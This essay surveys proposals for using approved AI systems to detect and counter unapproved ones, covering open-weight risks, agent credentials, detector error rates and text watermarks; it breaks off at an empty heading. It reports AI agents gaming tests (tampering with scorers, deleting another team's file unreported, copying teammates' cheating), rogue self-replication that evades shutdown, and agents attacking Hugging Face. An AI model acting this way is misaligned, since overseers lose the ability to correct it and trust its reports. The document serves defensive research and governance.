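# Using approved AI systems to detect and counter unapproved ones

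## What is proposed and what a reader needs to know first

One proposal in AI governance is to use approved AI systems to detect and counter unapproved ones. It responds to the problem that once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer switch it off or watch how people use it. Vetted AI systems would search from the outside for the text, online services and software agents that other models produce, identify the models behind them, and help stop the harmful ones. Banks and email providers already use narrow versions against fraud and phishing, but most of the rest has only been researched or argued for.

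A system is *sanctioned* if whoever runs the policing has approved it; the term is unrelated to economic sanctions. An *unsanctioned* system runs without that approval but is not necessarily harmful. Its operator may be a hobbyist, a hospital that wants to keep patient records on site, a careless start-up or a criminal gang. A *deployment* is a model in use somewhere, together with its operator, software and hardware. An *agent* is a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line, rather than only answering questions.

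### What a developer loses on release

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts models into seven levels of access, ranging from models no outsider can use, through those available by chatbot or programming interface, to those whose weights, data and code anyone may download and reuse. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights are public. It need not be open source, which usually also requires training code, data and a permissive licence. Meta's Llama models, for example, are released under restrictive licence terms and without training code.

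People want open weights for good reasons. A small laboratory can study a model it could not afford to train, and a developer can adapt one to a minority language. According to the same report, many users will have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards. A search for unapproved systems will therefore find many harmless ones.

A company that hosts its own model can train it to refuse some requests, filter its inputs and outputs, ban accounts, keep logs, and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how few of these controls still work once the model's weights are released. The filters are separate programs, so a person running the model at home can leave them out. Bans and logs work only while requests pass through the company's servers. The company also loses the ability to withdraw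 the model. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month from the hosting platform Hugging Face.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, easily removes refusals, even though they look sturdier because they are in the weights themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and that an attacker can get the model to write them. One of the two organisations behind the framework is Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models, so the framework is partly describing a developer's loss of control over its own models.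 Harmless, commonly used training data can also weaken a model's safeguards without anyone intending it.

One competent team can strip the safeguards from a model and upload the result for everyone else to use. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards.

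The largest models still take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and alter, so Tse and colleagues place the misuse risk of frontier open-weight models mainly with well-resourced actors. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data also survives release fairly well as a safeguard, because users cannot reactivate what a model never learned. But they can supply the missing information at run time, and filtering is aimed at specialised knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so it will not stop a model from writing scam emails. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with lead writers Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev and more than a hundred contributors, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

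### The three jobs

Tse and colleagues write that if a model turns out to be dangerous only after release, mitigation has to shift to the wider ecosystem, because nobody can take the weights back. The proposals to use approved AI systems against unapproved ones describe one way the ecosystem could respond. They give the approved systems three main tasks, all of which appear in some form among the research priorities of the Singapore Consensus.

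The first task is to decide whether a machine produced a given text, image or recording. Some developers add a *watermark*, a statistical signal that someone with the key can detect, to what their models generate. Where there is no watermark, a *detector* has to rely on the content alone.

The second task is to identify the model behind a service or an agent. A website may sell access to an assistant that is an altered copy of someone else's model, or an intruder on a company network may be an agent running on well-known open weights. Casper and colleagues frame the basic question as "What model is this?" and also ask what has changed since the model's release. Developers can plant marks in a model's weights to make it identifiable. *Fingerprinting* instead relies on patterns that occur naturally in a model's answers or actions.

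The third is finding deployments and stopping them. The Singapore Consensus calls for monitoring groups of agents after deployment so that someone can detect coordinated misuse campaigns and shut them down. Stopping a deployment here means that a person or company with the power to do so cuts off an account, a server or a payment.

Completing one of these jobs does not necessarily complete the next. An investigator who knows that a machine wrote a phishing email does not yet know which model wrote it. Learning that it was an altered copy of Alibaba's Qwen would not identify the operator, because anybody could have downloaded Qwen. Identifying the model is still useful, because it can show that two campaigns used the same tool or that a seller lied about its product. But finding the operator requires other evidence, such as network traces and payment records.

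The work is also at an early stage. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten language-model families released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations, and found that none mentioned techniques for tracing a model's origin. The developers may have used such techniques without reporting them. For agents, the Singapore Consensus reports the strongest agreement on credentials, meaning signed identifiers that an agent shows to the sites it visits, and much less maturity in detecting and remedying harmful behaviour. Some popular agent systems already ignore the "robots.txt" files in which websites state what automated visitors may do. Credentials help with operators who want their agents to be recognised, and the three jobs are needed because other operators do not.

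Detecting and countering unapproved AI systems differs from a company supervising its own models, though both may use AI for monitoring and the techniques overlap. A company can inspect its own model's prompts, accounts and internal computations, and can shut the model down. An outside system cannot shut the model down, and it works only from finished text, answers to whatever questions it can submit to a suspect service, or traffic arriving at a server.

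*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general version of this distinction. It separates "capability-modifying" measures, which change what AI systems can do or who gets access to them, from adaptation, which takes the spread of a capability as given and reduces the damage. Adaptation can make a harmful use harder or more expensive, block the first harm (for example, by spotting a machine-written phishing email before someone clicks on it), or limit what follows from that harm. The third job belongs partly to both categories, since persuading a hosting platform to delete a stripped model is an attempt to change who gets access. The International AI Safety Report calls such removals a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find copies stored elsewhere.

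### Where the idea comes from

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described an early version of the proposal in *Racing through a minefield* (2022). He divides the companies and governments that might build very powerful AI into cautious and incautious ones. He hopes that at any given time the cautious ones together can contain the rest, either by preventing them from deploying dangerous systems or by preventing those systems from causing a catastrophe. If the cautious ones abstained from building AI, they would probably face stronger systems than their own.

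Karnofsky's "global monitoring" would start with tests for dangerous AI systems and promises from companies to abide by the results. These would later develop into regulation and treaties. Eventually, governments would look for projects that use huge amounts of computing power and disclose nothing about safety, much as the United States watches for signs of other countries' nuclear weapons work. In a dire case, they might resort to cyberattacks or military force. Governments could use AI to watch for dangerous projects and even to interfere with them. "Defensive deployment" falls more to developers, who would hold a system back until it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe and then get it into wide use fast. With safe systems patching security holes and competing for business, a *misaligned* AI, one with aims its makers did not intend, would find it harder to break into other systems, earn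 money or gain allies.

Karnofsky's proposal fits open-weight models only loosely. Its monitors look for big projects, and building a frontier model uses so many chips and so much electricity that it is easier to detect than a downloaded copy running on a rented machine. Deciding which developers count as cautious is also a problem. Karnofsky concedes that a developer weighing whether to deploy will easily convince itself that its own systems are the safer ones. A scheme that divides AI into sanctioned and unsanctioned systems inherits that bias unless someone else decides which systems are sanctioned.

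*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio 2023) would take the decision away from developers. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, uses "rogue AI" to mean a powerful system that tries to carry out harmful goals, whether or not any human intended them. He argues that regulation will lower the risk of such systems but not eliminate it, because some countries will have weak rules, some companies and armies will cut corners, criminals will ignore the rules, and the rules may come late. He thinks the stakes are so high that even a small remaining risk is too much, so humanity needs a plan B, as he calls it in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*.

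Bengio proposes a network of non-profit laboratories in a coalition of democracies, under an umbrella organisation. The laboratories would be independent of any government but funded mostly by governments, and their only mission would be to build safe defensive AIs. Several laboratories are better than one because they can share progress, and because a rogue system that escaped from one would face several other systems at least as capable. Bengio also proposes safeguards against capture by companies or states, which are relevant to whether such policing entrenches those already in the lead.

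The essay gives little detail about what the defending AIs would do. It describes the threats (armies of automated trolls that study their targets, millions of coordinated computer viruses, bioweapons designed with AI help) and argues that people facing an enemy smarter than themselves should want helpers that are smarter too. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build an AI that is guaranteed to be safe, so a defender could itself go rogue. Since then, Bengio has continued to describe the threats without explaining how the defence would work. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists destructive chaos caused by weak actors, the concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs.

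The plan's secrecy matters a good deal in practice. In comments to a US advisory committee, Bengio described the laboratories' work as classified and shared only within the network. This is reasonable, since a rogue AI that can read the internet could read about any published defences. However, Casper and colleagues, a group that includes Bengio, conclude that openness about methods and evaluations is key to a rigorous science of managing open-weight models. They are writing about a wider field than countermeasures, so the two positions are compatible. Still, if outsiders cannot examine a detection method, people accused on the basis of its results have to take its error rate on trust.

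The most practical version is in Ali Nouri's *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Nouri argues that US policy has relied on denying advanced chips to rivals and on developers' own guardrails, and that neither can keep up with a technology so easy to copy. The article proposes adding a "digital immune system". Developers would train models on large amounts of normal activity and on known attack patterns until the models could flag deviations and contain a threat, if necessary before any human noticed it. A model trained on a power grid's normal readings could flag hidden code running at a substation. Another, built into a DNA synthesis line, could compare each order with a database of pathogen fragments and halt production if it found a match.

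Several kinds of organisation would run the immune system that Nouri proposes. Federal money would go through the defence research agency DARPA, the Energy Department's national laboratories and an expanded AI Safety Institute. A coalition of standards bodies, security agencies and industry would test the tools, and utilities, school systems and local governments would use them. The system mostly reacts to abnormal behaviour without identifying what is behind it, since it matters little to a substation operator whether an intruder was a person, a script or a fine-tuned model. This makes it easier to build than a system that has to identify its target, but less useful for finding the source. Its record is uneven. Nouri cites fraud detection at banks as a success but says that tools for detecting AI-made disinformation are not keeping up.

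Whether defenders can stay ahead at all is a separate argument, and none of the three authors settles it.

### Rogue replication

The most serious case such defences would have to handle is a deployment with no operator. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines rogue replication as what happens when an agent, or a small group of agents, becomes able to copy itself, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. The resulting population of agents outlives its original task and keeps running without anyone's authorisation. The organisation that first deployed the agent may believe the agent has been permanently shut down while copies are still running. The copies' actions still trace back to that organisation, although nobody there is overseeing them.

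According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites 2024 work by the evaluation group METR, the system has to earn money to pay for its operation, acquire new computing resources, install and maintain copies of itself on them, and adapt when circumstances or security measures change. Someone might catch it doing any of these things, because money passes through payment firms and rented computers belong to cloud companies. The developer's own tools stop working, because monitoring requests to its servers doesn't detect copies that run elsewhere, and switching off one server leaves the others running.

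Air, Reworr and colleagues (2026) have already demonstrated part of this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They distinguish two threats that would need very different policing. In the first, people deliberately release a self-replicating agent, a kind of AI worm, and the researchers warn that even actors with few resources may soon be able to do this. In the second, an agent replicates on its own initiative. Police can look for the person who made a worm, but there is no such person behind an agent acting for itself, so defenders would have only the copies and the machines they run on to pursue. AI agents also hacked an outside system, Hugging Face, earlier in 2026, as Stokel-Walker notes.

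Researchers disagree about how much open weights worsen the danger. Air and colleagues point out that a rogue agent built on a closed frontier model would first have to smuggle out its weights or recreate them. An agent built on an open-weight model can skip that step because the weights are public. Yet Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Both can be right for now, since skipping the step matters only if an open-weight model can complete the rest of the sequence and does so unprompted.

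The possible size of such a population is even harder to estimate. The most capable models may need specialised infrastructure, which limits how many copies could run and gives chip sellers and cloud companies some leverage. That leverage shrinks as smaller models improve. Air and colleagues expect containment to become much harder once self-replication works on cheap, common hardware. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* puts the problem at the limit of what organisations deploying agents can address through their own governance, because no party in an open environment has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere.

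### How often a test is wrong

Detecting a replicating agent, a scam website or a machine-written essay requires a test that flags some cases and lets others pass. Most such tests produce a score, and whoever runs the test picks a *decision threshold*, the score at which a case gets flagged. The *true positive rate* is the share of real targets that the test flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of non-targets that it flags.

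Suppose a detector gives each message a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for text that looks more machine-made, and its makers try it on 100 messages written by a model and 100 written by people. The numbers are invented:

| Decision threshold | Machine-written messages flagged (of 100) | Human-written messages flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 12 |
| 80 | 80 | 3 |
| 95 | 55 | 0 |

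At a threshold of 80, the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 3%. Raising the threshold on the same detector wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more machine text, and lowering it does the reverse. A claim that a detector "catches 95% of AI text" therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

The last row shows no false alarms among 100 human messages, which is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the makers would need to test roughly 30,000 human messages without a false alarm, and those messages would have to resemble the ones the detector will be used on.

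The chance that a flagged person is innocent differs from the false positive rate because it also depends on the *base rate*, the share of real targets among everything screened. When targets are rare, most of the people a good test flags can be innocent.

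## Deciding which systems are sanctioned and giving them credentials

Nobody can count false alarms until somebody decides which systems are approved. That decision could be based on who developed the model, a government register, safety test results, a platform's list of permitted agents (an allowlist), or an inspection of the individual deployment. Each of these would approve a different set of systems.

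| Ground for approval | Lets through | Shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's identity | Every model from a listed company, including its worst | Harmless models from unlisted developers, and altered copies of listed ones |
| Government register | Anyone who files the paperwork, honestly or not | Hobbyists, foreign developers and people who never heard of the register |
| Safety test results | Any model that passes, whoever made it | Models that nobody has paid to test |
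| Platform's allowlist | Agents the platform's owner knows and wants | Newcomers, and perhaps competitors |
| Individual deployment | A particular model, operator and set of permissions that someone has inspected | Anything uninspected, or changed since the inspection |

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers to submit insurance claims. The system would fail a check of the developer's identity, because the hospital altered the model, and probably a check of test results, because nobody has tested the altered copy. It could still pass an inspection of the deployment.

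### Approval by developer

A list of approved developers is easy to maintain because there are few large ones. It works only if each approved developer's models behave similarly to one another and better than other developers' models. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published figures relevant to both assumptions.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publicly records how AI models perform on 17 safety benchmarks. One covers reward hacking, which means getting past the check on a task without doing the task properly. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), this benchmark tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a storage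 area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The developer's name gives some indication of how often a model cheats, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. But rates also differ between models from the same developer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and its Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so approving all of Google's models because of that result would also approve Gemini 3.8 Flash.

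Approving closed models and rejecting open ones would not work either. The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%, where lower is better. The best of them did about as well as Google's closed Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%), and all four did better than xAI's closed Grok 4.7 (50.9%).

Approving a developer also approves the agents its customers run. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a group that it believes the Chinese state sponsored using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work, according to a report by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A developer's good reputation also doesn't guarantee that its own agents will behave well. About 700 OpenAI agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation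 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Approval by test results or by deployment

Judging each model on its own test results would separate Gemini 4 Neon from Gemini 3.8 Flash and give an unknown developer a way to qualify. Someone would have to set a pass mark, though, and the margins of error are wide. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so Gray Swan's test could not show whether that model meets a 5% limit.

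The choice of test matters as well. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead ranks models by how well their safeguards resist misuse. Tests can also miss things. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to search the records of its test runs for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may overlook some cases.

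Whoever runs the tests gains power over who gets approved. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, possibly including those it ranks, although it pays for its public evaluations itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes disputed results harder for outsiders to check. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes a legal requirement that governments test the most advanced models before release. This would reduce reliance on commercial testers, but a rule limited to the most advanced models would leave out most altered copies of open-weight models.

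A test result also stops being reliable once someone fine-tunes the model, and even an unaltered model can behave differently among other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer rejected it. The set-up made cheating tempting, and a third of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy, when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Still, a low cheating rate for a single agent is weak evidence about how a team of agents will behave.

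This favours approving the whole deployment, including the agent's permissions and the other agents it works with. It is also the most expensive basis for approval, because someone has to inspect every deployment and inspect it again when it changes. That may be affordable for agents that handle hospital records or bank transfers, but not for every hobbyist's script. A workable scheme would probably rely on test results for most purposes and reserve inspections for deployments where a mistake could do serious harm.

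### Marking the approved or catching the rest

Once there is a way to approve systems, defenders can either look for signs that a system is unapproved or give approved systems credentials to present. Looking for signs works without anyone's cooperation, but the methods have to keep up with new models and with operators trying to hide. They can also flag innocent people whose writing or traffic looks suspicious.

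Checking a credential is much easier than recognising a disguised agent, and a valid signature is very hard to forge without the key. The drawback is that every legitimate operator has to obtain credentials and keep them safe. Credentials are also useful only where an agent has to identify itself. An insurer can use them to protect its claims system, but someone reading an email can't use them to find out whether a machine wrote it.

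Credentials and detection work best together. If a site can recognise most of its legitimate agents, it can focus its detection effort on the rest. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend credentials mainly for this reason. They value the information credentials give about agent traffic and don't treat them as enough to stop attacks alone. They expect that agents running on an attacker's own copy of a model will usually carry no credential.

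### How an agent credential works

Mittelsteadt and colleagues give an example that uses OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A), a proposed extension of a login system that many websites use. In it, an imaginary hospital, Tokenridge General, wants an agent to submit claims to an insurer, LLMutual.

The hospital first registers the agent with an identity provider, a service that issues credentials and confirms that they are valid. The provider issues a signed token with a unique identifier, Agent85CTQ. The token also lists the agent's status (active), the hospital, the underlying model, the only action the agent may take (submitting claims), and the staff member who authorised it.

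The agent presents this token when it contacts the insurer. The issuer signs the token with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the token is genuine and unaltered. The insurer's server checks the signature against a trusted registry, which also shows whether Agent85CTQ is still active. The server then checks whether the token allows the agent's request.

From then on, the insurer logs what the agent does under its identifier. In the example, the agent requests the patient's past insurance records, which its token doesn't cover. The insurer's security team blocks the agent, warns the health sector's information-sharing body and contacts the hospital. The hospital finds that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent, and terminates it. A registry can also mark an identifier as revoked, so other sites that check it will refuse the agent too.

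Web Bot Auth, a proposed web standard, works without a credential issuer. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. The agent's provider creates its own keys, keeps the private key, and publishes the public key at a web address it controls. Each request carries a signature made with the private key, a description of what the signature covers, and the address of the public key. The signature must cover the site the agent is visiting and the key's address, and it includes a creation time and an expiry time.

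The site fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the site can log the key's address and allow, limit or block later requests from the same source. The provider can replace a key without losing its identity by publishing the new key beside the old one and then removing the old one. If a key is stolen, the provider can withdraw it by removing it from the list, though a site may go on accepting the key until it refreshes its stored copy.

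No central body can revoke a Web Bot Auth identity for the whole web. A site can block the identity's address, but the agent's operator can set up another, and the draft gives sites no way to share their opinions of an agent. Meunier and Major say that the protocol is for honest agents that want sites to recognise them, and that a valid signature doesn't show that an agent is benign. Because anyone can sign, a signature amounts to approval only if a site, a government or some other body keeps a list of vetted addresses.

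A companion draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, would let a provider publish a "Signature Agent Card" with its own statements of the agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that the existing proposals are better at verifying who issued or operates an agent than at verifying what it is. If a token names a model that passed a safety test, the site generally can't confirm that the agent runs an unaltered copy of that model. Cloud companies could confirm part of this for agents on their own machines, but few do yet.

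Web Bot Auth was still a draft in late 2026, though Cloudflare already checks its signatures. The current version dates from 1 September 2026 and expires in March 2027 unless the working group replaces it. The group had planned to send its specifications for final review by 30 April 2026, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, but the September version had not reached that stage. Mittelsteadt and colleagues count dozens of incompatible identity schemes with no clear leader, so a site may receive a valid credential that it cannot read.

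### What a missing credential proves

Most agents today have no lasting credential that a site can verify, so a missing one proves very little. How much that would change with wider adoption is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that 10,000 agents visit a site, that 100 of them are malicious, and that none of the malicious ones has a credential. The numbers are invented:

| Legitimate agents with a credential | Legitimate agents without one | Malicious agents without one | Chance that an agent without one is malicious |
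|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7,920 | 100 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 100 | 2.0% |
| 80% | 1,980 | 100 | 4.8% |
| 95% | 495 | 100 | 16.8% |

The site knows that 1% of its visiting agents are malicious. At 20% adoption, an agent without a credential has only a 1.2% chance of being malicious. At 95% adoption, the chance rises to about one in six, but most agents without a credential are still legitimate. If the site blocked them all, it would turn away 495 harmless agents to stop 100 malicious ones out of every 10,000 visitors.

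A missing credential is better used to decide which agents to examine more closely. As adoption rises from 20% to 95%, the number of agents that need a closer look falls from 8,020 to 595. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest stricter logging and tighter request limits for these agents. They also suggest monitoring the ratio of identified to unidentified traffic, since a sudden change could reveal a large automated campaign even when no single visit looks suspicious.

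The calculation depends on attackers not having credentials. If *a* is the share of legitimate agents with a credential and *m* is the share of malicious agents with one, a missing credential multiplies the odds that an agent is malicious by (1 − *m*) / (1 − *a*). At 95% adoption, if no attackers have credentials, the multiplier is 1 / 0.05, or 20. If half the malicious agents obtain credentials, the multiplier falls to 10 and the chance in the last row drops from 16.8% to 9.2%.

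At 20% adoption, the same assumption makes an agent without a credential less likely to be malicious than the average agent (0.6% versus 1%), because attackers are more likely than honest operators to carry one. This could easily happen under a scheme like Web Bot Auth, where anyone can create an identity, unless sites distinguish vetted addresses from the rest.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that credentials bring benefits even if only a plurality of agents carry them. This is plausible for agents with credentials, because a site can learn their normal behaviour and contact their operators. It is much less plausible that a site could draw conclusions about agents without them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose starting with critical infrastructure, such as health care and finance. This partly addresses the problem, since regulators could bring adoption close to 95% in one sector long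 before the rest of the web reached that level.

The example also assumes that the site can tell agents from people. An agent that uses an ordinary browser can look just like a human visitor, and people don't carry agent credentials. If the site at 95% adoption also had 100,000 human visitors whom it couldn't tell apart from agents, the chance that a visitor without a credential was a malicious agent would be about 0.1%.

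### Stolen credentials and privacy

Someone who steals a private key can sign requests as its owner until sites stop accepting that key. Under Web Bot Auth's minimum requirements, a signature covers the name of the site but not the page or the content of the request. Anyone who gets hold of a signed request can therefore, without the key, attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expires.

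Short expiry times reduce this risk. Meunier and Major recommend at most 24 hours, and Cloudflare recommends about one minute. An agent can also make its signature cover the page, the type of request and the content, so that the signature is useless for anything else. A site can ask for a *nonce*, a value meant to be used once, which lets it spot a repeated signature. Cloudflare's implementation doesn't check nonces, so it relies more heavily on short expiry times.

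None of this helps when an attacker hijacks the agent itself, as at Tokenridge General, because the token is genuine and the agent is allowed to use it. The insurer noticed only because the agent went beyond its stated permissions. A hijacked agent that stays within its permissions can do damage that looks routine in the logs until investigators piece the events together, so sites still have to monitor agents with valid credentials.

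The features that make credentials useful to investigators also create a privacy problem. A lasting identifier lets organisations link an agent's visits to different sites, and a record of who delegated what to whom can reveal business relationships. Tokenridge's token even names an employee. Keeping such records in case of a future investigation is also hard to reconcile with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which requires organisations to limit the personal data they hold.

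Technical measures can reduce this privacy risk. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, an agent can prove that it has permission to make a payment without revealing who gave the permission. Organisations can also report incidents under pseudonyms, so that a central body can see that the same agent appears in several reports without learning who filed them. Limiting how long sites keep the records would help too. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that these methods add complexity and that few organisations use them, so they suggest financial help if the burden on adopters is high.

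Web Bot Auth avoids much of the problem by identifying the service behind an agent rather than the person using it. But a site may then be unable to tell one customer's agent from another's. If one customer of a large provider misbehaves, the site has to either ask the provider to find the culprit or block the provider's address, which also shuts out all the provider's other customers.

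## Putting a watermark into an open-weight model

A phishing email or a fake review carries no credential, so a reader can trace it only through its wording. To watermark the text, the developer makes the model favour some words in a pattern that readers don't notice but someone with the key can test for. Companies that run their own models can already do this quite well. It is much harder with an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can alter them.

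### The green-list watermark

Much of the work on marking text builds on a method from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The watermark intervenes between the scoring and the draw:

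1. The software feeds the previous token, usually with a secret key, into a function whose result looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses the result to split the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list".
3. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

The split depends on the previous token, so a token that is green in one place may be red in the next. As a result, the watermark doesn't make any particular words obviously more common in the text.

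The bonus has the most effect where several continuations are plausible. A bonus of 2, a typical setting, multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If two continuations are equally likely and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. After "Barack", though, "Obama" may have a 99% chance. Even if "Obama" is red and every alternative is green, the model will still write it 93% of the time. This protects the quality of the text but leaves very little of the watermark in predictable passages.

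Anyone with the key can test a text without access to the model. The tester recreates the split at each position, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

Here *G* is the number of green tokens in the text, *T* is the total number of tokens tested, and *g* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A writer who doesn't know the lists will use about *gT* green tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of that count, so *z* measures how many standard deviations *G* is above *gT*.

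If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens contains 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text of that length with 140 green tokens has a *z* of 5.7, and one with 115 has a *z* of 2.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, so the test flags the first text and not the second. At that threshold, an unmarked text has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of being flagged.

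The second text may still carry a weak mark that would take a longer text to detect. The second text's share of green tokens is 57.5%. If a longer text kept up that share, *z* would grow with the square root of the length, as 0.15 × √T, and reach 4 at about 710 tokens, or roughly 500 English words. Halving the excess over chance would quadruple the length needed.

In their main experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, continue about 500 news articles for 200 tokens each. The watermarked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the test detected 98.4% of them at a threshold of 4. It flagged none of the human-written continuations. But 500 human texts are far too few to confirm a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, so that figure is a calculation that assumes the tokens are independent. Repetition breaks this assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack",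 a journalist's profile of him gains a green token every time the full name appears. Counting each pair of tokens only once largely solves the problem.

Most of the missed texts were predictable. In one, which scored below zero, the model had reproduced a footballer's quotation almost word for word from its training data. Code is also predictable, since the start of a line often determines the rest. A text watermark is therefore likely to be weaker evidence about malicious code than about propaganda.

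Google's Gemini products use SynthID-Text, a watermark related to the green list. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them. A key decides each match, and the winner becomes the next token. Averaged over possible keys, this leaves the probability of each next token unchanged, whereas the green-list bonus distorts it. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) compared the two on 200-token news texts from the open-weight model Qwen3-4B-Base. With thresholds that wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the tests detected 98.6% of texts marked with SynthID and 96.4% of those marked with a moderate green list. SynthID also reduced writing quality less.

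### Moving the mark into the weights

Both methods add the watermark while the model generates text. The code that adds it is separate from the weights, as a hosted model's filters are. Anyone who runs the weights with their own software therefore gets text without a watermark, even if they make no attempt to remove it.

The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to change the weights before release, so that the model produces marked text even when run with ordinary software. One way is *distillation*, which means training one model to imitate another. The developer runs a copy of the model with the green list switched on and trains the model to reproduce the copy's altered probabilities. The original green-list test then works on the trained model's output.

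The trained model learns the pattern imperfectly, though. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that one such model used green tokens noticeably less often than the model it was imitating. Their method, OpenMark, trains the language model together with a small companion network that selects which tokens to favour in each context, instead of fixing the lists in advance. Training the two together produces a pattern that the language model can learn. The developer publishes the language model and keeps the companion network as the detector.

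Zhao and colleagues start from a different method, GaussMark, which adds a small amount of secret random noise to some of the model's weights. To test a text, the developer calculates how those weights in the original model would have to change to make the text more likely. If the marked model wrote the text, these changes tend to line up with the secret noise. For unrelated text, the alignment follows a known bell curve, so the developer can set the false positive rate in advance, as with the green list. MarkTune then trains the noisy model further, rewarding it for text that scores highly on this test and penalising it for losing quality.

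*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) alters only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into scores for the next token. The altered layer chooses among a set of green lists based on the meaning of the text so far, so a paraphrase should tend to select the same list. The detector compares how likely the text is under the marked model and under the original.

These detectors are more demanding than a count of green tokens. MarkTune's and OpenStamp's both have to run a full language model on every text they check, which would be expensive for a platform screening millions of posts. OpenStamp's scores for unmarked text also follow no known distribution, because typical scores vary with who or what wrote the text. Its false positive rate therefore has to be measured on samples, and may not hold for other kinds of writing. The original weights also have to stay secret,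 because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and recover the mark. This makes the method useless for models whose unmarked weights are already public.

### How well the marks last

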